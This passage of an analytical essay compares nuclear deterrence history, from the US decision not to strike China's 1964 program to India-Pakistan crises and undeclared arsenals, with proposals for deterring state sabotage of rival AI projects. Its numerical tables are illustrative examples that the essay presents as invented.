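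Johnson was right to worry that the United States might miss some sites. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and watched a suspected reactor at Baotou. The bomb actually used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson believed was unfinished and might never be completed. The plant had been producing suitable uranium since January 1964, and a successful raid on Baotou would have left it running.

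On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers agreed that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to attack it alone and unprovoked. They left open the possibility of attacking if war broke out, or of acting jointly with the Soviets. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador made clear that Moscow took a Chinese bomb for granted, and China tested one on October 16.

Some officials still favored force. George Rathjens, who worked on arms control, argued that Robert Johnson had underestimated the danger, since the United States would suffer far more than China from losing two or three of its largest cities. In 1965 navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

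Burr and Richelson give several reasons why the United States did not attack. The president badly wanted to avoid war with China, the Soviets would not take part, and an election was only weeks away. He may also have accepted Robert Johnson's view that the United States could live with a nuclear China. This episode resembles MAIM more closely than anything in the later rivalry, because the target was an unfinished program that China could not yet use to retaliate. The United States held back largely because it believed that finishing the program would change little. A president who shared Kennedy's fears might have decided differently, and MAIM's supporters expect governments to believe that superintelligence would change a great deal.

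### How a few hidden missiles came to deter

China had tested a nuclear weapon by 1969 but still lacked a working deterrent. That year, after fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear attack on China, and one of their diplomats asked how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, writes that China then had two H-6 bombers, which were slow and easy to detect, and a few missiles that took a long time to fuel. Most of China's top leaders left Beijing, and the country's nuclear forces went on alert.

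The Soviet Union did not attack, but a former Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Moscow was not afraid of China's nuclear potential at the time. A Soviet marshal reportedly said that a large nuclear strike would mean world war, and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. The most dangerous moment in China's nuclear history is therefore better evidence that China's size and huge army deterred an attack than that its bombs did.

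Wu explains what came later by first-strike uncertainty, the probability that a country that attacks first will suffer nuclear retaliation. By the earlier break-even calculation, ignoring the resources the attacker uses in the strike, a first strike is worthwhile only if this probability is below V/(V + D), where V is the gain from disarming the enemy and D is the harm from retaliation. If disarming China is worth 50 and the harm from losing some cities is 950, a 5 percent chance of retaliation is enough to make an attack not worthwhile. Wu quotes Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary, who gave the same figure from experience. Healey thought that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, although it took 95 percent to reassure the Europeans.

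Wu studied how much uncertainty was enough in practice by looking for the point at which foreign governments changed their minds about China's ability to retaliate. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger said that the United States could not disarm the Soviet Union but had some ability to disarm China. By 1974 American intelligence judged that China had a "modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union. In between, China had deployed the DF-3, a mobile missile that could be hidden. China had only about 25 of them, and each needed a convoy of trucks and four hours of preparation.

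Chinese leaders did not share this confidence. Their missile troops could not launch a missile without outside technicians until an exercise in 1977, and Wu dates the leaders' confidence to 1984, when the missile force began combat duty. Foreign analysts could count missiles but could not easily tell whether the crews could fire them, so they probably assumed that they could.

Even then, China did not do everything it could to make retaliation certain. It kept most of its mobile missiles in garrisons and stored their warheads separately, so it needed warning of an attack to prepare them. Its missile submarines were noisy, and it had only about 240 warheads in 2011. Wu thinks Chinese leaders put political control of the weapons ahead of the weapons' survival. Treaties required the United States and the Soviet Union to disclose where their silos were, but China hid its own because it relied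 partly on an attacker's uncertainty for its defense.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to examine hypothetical attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Such models usually estimate how many weapons the attacker finds and destroys, and how many of the rest can still reach their targets. China's ability to retaliate was far from assured, and Wu concludes that China needs very little certainty to feel that it can deter an attack. The 1984 result is especially relevant because Chinese leaders began to trust their nuclear force that year.

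Other scholars describe China's strategy as "assured retaliation", a term M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros used in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010). That article is partly about why China tolerated so much vulnerability for decades. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), Cunningham and Fravel expected China to keep this strategy even though American missile defenses, surveillance and long-range conventional weapons threatened it. They thought China would avoid an arms race and instead allow a little ambiguity about its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, leaving American planners less sure how China would respond to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces.

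The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Wu agrees that China wants assured retaliation and has worked toward it, but argues that China has managed without it.

### Should Washington accept vulnerability?

If China's deterrent depends on some of its missiles surviving an attack, it matters whether the United States is trying to find them all. American officials have avoided saying whether they accept mutual vulnerability with China, and Glaser and Fetter report that Chinese experts took this silence as a sign that something was seriously wrong. Talmadge (2019) judged in *China and Nuclear Weapons* that China was mostly trying to make its weapons more survivable and was not giving up its no-first-use policy. The improvements still caused anxiety in Washington.

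Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, recommend that the United States stop trying to keep a damage-limitation capability against China, meaning the ability to blunt an attack by destroying Chinese weapons. They think China can defeat the effort and that the capability would add nothing to American deterrence. They also argue that pursuing it would worsen relations and make escalation more likely in a crisis. In a separate brief, Glaser adds that the effort could raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized Chinese launch.

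Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that damage limitation is technically much more feasible in a long arms race than Glaser and Fetter allow, and that it can make a vital contribution to American strategy. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, also disputed Glaser and Fetter's article in Kroenig, Glaser and Fetter (2017), *Correspondence*. He has long argued that nuclear superiority helps a state in a crisis because that state has less to lose if war comes.

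Suppose that in a crisis over Taiwan, the harm to the United States would be 20 from giving way (S) and 1,000 from a nuclear war (N). Under the earlier S/N rule for crises between nuclear powers, it should accept a risk of war of up to 2 percent. If damage limitation cut N to 400, the acceptable risk would rise to 5 percent, which might be enough to make China back down. If it cut N only to 900, the acceptable risk would rise only to 2.2 percent. Kroenig's argument therefore depends on damage limitation working very well, and Green and Long disagree with Glaser and Fetter about whether it can.

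### China's buildup

According to *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025), China had about two dozen intercontinental missiles at the end of the Cold War and around eight dozen by 2021. That year, researchers discovered that it was building hundreds of new silos. *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025) cites a Pentagon estimate of about 400 intercontinental missiles, though by another estimate only about 100 of them can reach the continental United States. China can now launch nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. Its stockpile had grown to around 600 warheads by 2025, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

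The table shows how having more missiles raises the probability that at least one survives an attack. It assumes that the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chinese intercontinental missiles | Attacker destroys each with 90% chance | 99% chance | 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (end of the Cold War) | 92% | 21% | 2% |
| 96 (2021) | Over 99% | 62% | 9% |
| 400 (2025) | Over 99% | 98% | 33% |

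By Healey's 5 percent standard, even 24 missiles would deter any attacker that was not almost perfect, so China hardly needed 400. But the missiles' chances of survival are not really independent, since a spy with a list of every garrison could expose them all at once. Missile defenses might also stop a single surviving missile. The Clinton administration's 1999 plan aimed to intercept up to 20 missiles, roughly the number China could then fire at the United States, and Wieninger thinks this probably explains much of the growth in China's arsenal up to 2021. According to ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*, a retired Chinese colonel said in 2020 that in some American assessments, which he did not identify, only one Chinese warhead survived a first strike and reached American soil.

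Missile defense is a weaker explanation for the hundreds of silos that followed, because the United States still has only 44 interceptors. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) examines debates among Chinese strategists and finds growing fear that American conventional weapons could hit China's nuclear forces, and that the United States might use nuclear weapons on a limited scale in a regional war. In such a security dilemma, each side frightens the other by arming to protect itself.

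Other writers put more weight on China's ambition. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) concludes that the buildup could make China a qualitative nuclear peer of the United States, with options beyond retaliation. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, contrasts technical explanations with political ones and notes that Chinese officials want the two countries to stabilize their political relationship before dealing with nuclear issues. Kakihara (2026) also reviews the idea that China could use its nuclear forces as a shield while fighting a conventional war in its region.

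These explanations can all be partly true, but they suggest different American policies. If China mainly fears for its retaliatory force, limits on American missile defense might slow the buildup. They would do much less if China wants the arsenal of a great power or a shield for a war over Taiwan. American planners cannot see which motive matters most, so they would probably worry about 400 missiles in any of these cases. Part of CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) covers what some Chinese strategists have written about "asymmetric strategic stability", in which two countries with very unequal forces remain vulnerable to each other. The buildup is narrowing the gap between Chinese and American forces, and so far it has made Washington more anxious.

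### Why doubt protects missiles better than AI projects

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) claims that even a low chance of one weapon surviving can deter a first strike. China's history is consistent with this claim but does not prove it, because the United States had little reason to attack in the 1970s and 1980s, when it was courting China as a partner against the Soviet Union. That history is better evidence that the weaker side will try to escape its vulnerability to a first strike. China tolerated this vulnerability for decades, when it was poor and the Cultural Revolution had severely disrupted its missile industry, but it built mobile missiles and then hundreds of silos as it became able to.

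A small chance of survival would protect an AI project much less than it protects a nuclear arsenal, because a surviving missile can destroy a city, while a surviving data center can only keep running. Suppose again that success is worth 50 to the attacker. If there is a 30 percent chance that something survives, attacking the missiles brings an expected gain of 35 and an expected loss of 285. Sabotaging the AI project brings the same expected gain, and if the saboteur expects to lose only 5 from the attempt, the net gain is 30. The chance of survival would have to exceed 90 percent before the saboteur should expect a net loss, compared with 5 percent for an attack on the missiles. Only the threat of retaliation by other means would change this.

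Secrecy could make an attack on an AI project more likely. In the 1970s, foreign governments thought China's missile force was stronger than its own leaders did, which made an attack less attractive. But a government that overestimates a rival's secret AI project will think it has more to fear if the project is completed, and less time to stop it.

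## India, Pakistan and undeclared nuclear arsenals

China deterred stronger rivals partly by hiding its missiles. Pakistan has relied more on threatening to use nuclear weapons early, because it fears that India could defeat it in a conventional war. India spent $92.1 billion on its armed forces in 2025, several times as much as Pakistan, but the two countries' nuclear arsenals are much closer in size. India had about 190 warheads in early 2026, according to figures from the research institute SIPRI reported in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

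Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, explains how this imbalance affects each side's policy. India can meet most threats with conventional forces, so it wants to keep any war non-nuclear and has had a no-first-use policy since 2003. Pakistan has no such policy and regards its arsenal as an equalizer.

### Pakistan's threat of early nuclear use

The political scientist Vipin Narang describes three nuclear postures that regional powers have adopted. A state with a catalytic posture hints that it is preparing its weapons, so that a powerful friend will step in to end a crisis. A state with an assured retaliation posture promises to retaliate against a nuclear attack, as India does. A state with an asymmetric escalation posture threatens to use nuclear weapons first if a stronger army invades. Narang (2010) argues in *Posturing for Peace?* that Pakistan switched from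 a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998, the year both countries openly tested nuclear weapons.

Pakistan's nuclear threat is mainly against Indian ground forces, probably after they have entered Pakistan. Narang's *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture*, published by the Belfer Center, describes two ways the threat could deter India. Pakistan's leaders might order a nuclear attack fairly early in a war, or a local commander might launch one without waiting for orders. To make the threat believable, the army has to give lower-level officers some control over the weapons. This increases the risk of theft or unauthorized use, especially in a crisis, when the army would be moving weapons out of storage.

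Pakistani officials describe a higher threshold. In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw the arsenal, said that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilized it politically. In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (2026), Moeed Yusuf, a former Pakistani national security adviser, and Rizwan Zeb interpret this list as reassurance that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons early. They also find no public evidence that Pakistan has ever begun preparing its weapons for use in a crisis. But in 2011 Pakistan announced the test of a very short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, which would be useful mainly against an invading army.

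### India's interest in disarming Pakistan

If Pakistan used one small nuclear weapon against Indian tanks on Pakistani soil, India's official doctrine would call for massive retaliation, which most observers take to mean destroying Pakistani cities. But many doubt that an Indian leader would kill millions of civilians in response to an attack on soldiers. A smaller nuclear response would be more believable, though Pakistan could then destroy an Indian city with its long-range missiles.

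In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), Clary and Narang argue that this dilemma has tempted some Indian officials to consider destroying Pakistan's long-range nuclear weapons, perhaps before Pakistan has used any. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2016 of a "gray area" in which India might strike first if it was certain that an enemy was about to launch. India has also bought or built satellites that take sharper images, long-range drones, more accurate missiles and missile defenses. It can now launch some of its nuclear weapons within minutes.

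This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because officials were mostly giving personal views, India has not changed its published doctrine, and much of the equipment has other uses. Sood maintains that India sees nuclear weapons only as a way to deter nuclear threats.

Clary and Narang doubt that a disarming attack would work. If India destroyed 90 percent of Pakistan's long-range weapons, perhaps five missiles would remain. Even if India had an 80 percent chance of intercepting each one, it would have only a 33 percent chance of stopping all five. Pakistan could also scatter its aircraft among dozens of airfields, and India might need nearly 100 warheads to be confident of destroying them. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircrews flew nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles and probably destroyed no launchers, though they thought they had destroyed about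 80.

Pakistan still has to take the possibility of a disarming attack seriously. It has tested a missile with several warheads to get past Indian defenses, but such a missile is also a more tempting target. Fear of an attack could create first-strike instability in a crisis. General K. Sundarji, a former Indian army chief quoted by the Stimson Center, dismissed fears of disarming strikes between small nuclear powers as think-tank myths. He may be right that no sensible leader would try one, but a frightened leader might not trust the other side to be sensible.

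### From Kargil to May 2025

In February 1999 the two prime ministers met in Lahore, and some Indian officials hoped nuclear weapons had made another war impossible. Within months India discovered Pakistani soldiers on heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. The heights overlooked the road that supplied Indian forces farther north. Pakistan at first claimed the intruders were Kashmiri militants. India attacked uphill and used its air force, but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. The fighting ended in July after Pakistan had lost the heights or withdrawn from them.

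In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed Pakistan and mobilized nearly 800,000 troops, and Pakistan mobilized in response. After militants attacked a bus and an army camp in May 2002, killing 31 people, Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles in four days. India planned attacks across the Line of Control but did not carry them out, and in October it began withdrawing its troops. By then Pakistan had banned some militant groups under American pressure.

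The Indian army's slow mobilization had given foreign governments time to intervene, so the army planned for quicker, smaller attacks under a doctrine known as Cold Start. But India did not attack after terrorists from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. A former Indian army chief said that Pakistan's nuclear threat had deterred India. In 2016, after militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri in Kashmir, India announced that its special forces had raided targets across the Line of Control. Pakistan denied that the raids had happened, so it did not have to respond.

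India went further in February 2019. After a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a terrorist camp near Balakot, well inside Pakistan. Pakistani aircraft struck back the next day. Yusuf and Zeb say the pilots aimed about 500 yards from their targets to show what they could have hit. Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. India reportedly prepared to fire missiles, but Pakistan released the pilot and the crisis ended.

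The fighting in May 2025 was much heavier. After gunmen killed 26 tourists in Kashmir, India hit nine sites that it linked to terrorists, two of them in cities in Pakistan's heartland. It avoided military targets at first, but Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), Pakistan then sent waves of drones into India, and India attacked Pakistani air defense radars. On the last night, Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles, and India struck air bases across Pakistan.

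Both countries still observed some limits. Neither appears to have flown piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, and ground fighting stayed close to the Line of Control. The two sides accepted a ceasefire on May 10 after American officials intervened. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died.

No comparable fighting seems to have followed by November 2026. That month, in Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026), Munir Akram, who was Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations during the 2002 crisis, accused India of creating conditions that could trigger another conflict.

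### Did nuclear weapons limit the fighting?

All these crises stopped far short of the 1971 war, in which India helped turn East Pakistan into Bangladesh. Sood credits leaders on both sides with containing escalation rather well. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes this partly to both countries' confidence that neither will force the other to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear war. Fear of nuclear war helps maintain that confidence.

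Nuclear weapons may also have encouraged the attacks that began the crises, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* quotes the strategist Glenn Snyder, who thought the Soviets could get away with "minor ventures" during the Cold War. Kargil resembles such a venture. Indian intelligence analysts had concluded in the early 1990s that Pakistan would use its nuclear capability to keep supporting violence in Kashmir while limiting India's response. But Pakistan had also sent fighters into Kashmir in 1965, before either country had the bomb, so nuclear weapons cannot be the only cause.

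*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) supports the broader argument with a statistical test. It finds that a pair of states moving from nuclear instability to nuclear stability becomes 950 percent more likely to have a militarized dispute. If the original chance was 2 percent, it would rise to 21 percent. Militarized disputes include threats and small clashes as well as wars, so this result is compatible with nuclear weapons preventing larger wars. In South Asia, nuclear weapons could have both effects, making Pakistan more willing to start a crisis and India less willing to end it by invading.

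Luck and outside help may explain some of the restraint too. During the Mumbai crisis, a caller pretending to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with an attack, and Pakistan's military made extra preparations. Hours passed before the American secretary of state confirmed that the call was a hoax. In May 2025, India struck the Nur Khan air base, just over a mile from the headquarters responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Christopher Clary said in an interview carried by BusinessWorld that Pakistan might have seen this attack as more dangerous than India intended.

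Yusuf and Zeb think American mediation is central to how these crises end, and that both governments aim many of their threats at Washington. India rejects this account and insists that its disputes with Pakistan are bilateral, but *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) says President Trump "had a point" about the danger in 2025. However, a government that expects Washington to stop a war may be more willing to start a crisis.

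The small number of cases makes it hard to choose among these explanations. Yusuf and Zeb count six militarized crises between the 1998 tests and May 2025. If each had a 10 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of getting through all six without it would still be 53 percent. The Stimson Center counts only three episodes anywhere of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear powers. Narang acknowledges in his chapter *The Sources of Regional Power Nuclear Postures* that there are too few regional nuclear powers for a strong test.

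These cases are also far from a random sample. Countries with dangerous enemies are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so two nuclear-armed countries may fight often for the same reasons they armed. Crises are much easier to count than attacks that leaders considered and abandoned. Trager reports evidence that selection does not explain the statistical result, but no method can identify most of the attacks that deterrence may have prevented.

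### Arsenals that nobody had confirmed

India and Pakistan were suspected nuclear powers before 1998. India had exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974, and by the late 1980s both countries could probably assemble a few bombs. Neither admitted to having an arsenal, a practice scholars call opacity.

In the 1980s McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, used the term "existential deterrence" for the caution that comes from the existence of nuclear weapons and from uncertainty about what would happen in a war, regardless of doctrines or declared threats. He was writing about superpowers with large forces that could survive an attack. Others extended the idea to countries whose rivals only suspected that they had a few bombs.

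The political scientist Devin Hagerty argued that undeclared nuclear arsenals helped deter India and Pakistan from going to war in 1990. An uprising had begun in Indian Kashmir, India accused Pakistan of arming the rebels, and both armies moved troops. Pakistani infiltration into Kashmir had led to war in 1965, but in 1990 both sides backed down. Hagerty attributed this to each side's suspicion that the other could deliver a few nuclear weapons. In his account, neither side could be sure of destroying all the other's weapons in a first strike, so deterrence did not require a public doctrine or a proven second-strike capability.

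There are serious doubts about how dangerous the crisis was. In 1993 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that Pakistan had put nuclear-armed aircraft on alert. The American ambassadors to both countries later said they had seen no evidence of this, and American military attachés who visited the border areas found no sign of an imminent attack. If India was not planning to attack, Pakistan's suspected bombs had little to deter. President George H. W. Bush also sent an envoy, Robert Gates, to calm both governments, so outside mediation may explain the absence of war here too.

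Narang (*What Does it Take to Deter?*, 2013) objects more generally to the "existential bias" of assuming that merely having nuclear weapons deters conventional attack, and thinks a state's nuclear posture also matters. On that view, Pakistan's weapons did less to frighten India in 1990 than to draw in the United States, which was the purpose of a catalytic posture. The 1990 crisis is consistent with Hagerty's argument but is weak evidence for it.

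Israel had probably possessed nuclear weapons for several years when Egypt and Syria attacked it in October 1973. It had never confirmed this, though Arab governments had good reason to suspect it. The suspicion did not prevent the war. According to one Israeli account, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan proposed on the second day of the war that Israel prepare for a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused.

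Some scholars think Israel's arsenal still limited the attack. Egypt and Syria were fighting for territory that Israel had captured in 1967, and Egypt at first advanced only a few miles beyond the Suez Canal. But Egyptian troops needed to stay within range of their air defense missiles, and Egypt wanted a limited victory that would force negotiations, so it could have made the same plan even if Israel had no nuclear weapons. Either way, Egypt and Syria evidently did not expect Israel to answer an attack on occupied territory by destroying Cairo or Damascus.

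### Suspected bombs and suspected AI projects

Opacity can deter a rival only if the rival suspects a finished weapon that could kill its people. An unfinished AI project is not such a weapon, so a government could not protect a secret project in the same way, by letting rivals wonder how advanced it is.

The table compares the two cases with invented numbers. An attacker gains 50 by attacking a country suspected of having a bomb, but loses 950 if the bomb exists and the country uses it. If a dangerous AI project succeeded, its rival would lose 300. The rival loses 5 by sabotaging the project, and the sabotage stops it half the time.

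| Chance that the suspicion is right | Net gain from attacking the suspected nuclear power | Net gain from sabotaging the suspected AI project |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.5 | −3.5 |
| 10% | −45 | 10 |
| 50% | −425 | 70 |

As suspicion grows, a rival has less reason to attack a nuclear power but more reason to sabotage an AI project. Hinting that an AI project is almost finished could therefore be the worst choice for its owner. Hinting that it is already finished might deter an attack, but only if the rival believes the new AI could strike back.

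Nuclear programs also pass through this dangerous stage. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, before either target had a bomb. In the early 1980s India reportedly considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but did not. Pakistan could have retaliated against India's nuclear reactors at Trombay, on the edge of Bombay, and spread radioactivity over the city. Bombing an AI data center would not endanger people nearby in that way, so a state would need some other threat to deter attacks on its own.

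A country with weak conventional forces might copy Pakistan and threaten to use nuclear weapons early if a rival attacked its data centers. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Narang worried that the apparent success of Pakistan's posture, which he calls asymmetric escalation, would encourage other states to adopt it. A nuclear threat over a data center is hard to believe, so to make it credible, such a state might have to loosen control of its nuclear weapons even further than Pakistan has.

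The South Asian crises suggest that states may not keep tolerating repeated, deniable sabotage. India did not retaliate militarily for the Mumbai attack, but its responses to later attacks, in 2016, 2019 and 2025, became steadily larger. Denials can make escalation worse. In May 2025 Pakistan publicly denied its first drone attack, so many Pakistanis saw India's retaliation as unprovoked aggression. If a government secretly sabotaged a rival's AI project and then denied it, its own public would be similarly unprepared for the rival's response. The United States and China would also have trouble finding a mediator with as much influence over them as Washington has had over India and Pakistan.

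India and Pakistan have one practice that AI rivals could copy. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January 1 they exchange lists of where these are. They did so even in 2002, with their armies mobilized along the border. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and they could put this into practice by exchanging lists of protected AI data centers. But each country would have the most reason to omit the projects that would alarm its rival, and a rival that discovered an omission would probably assume the project was a serious threat.
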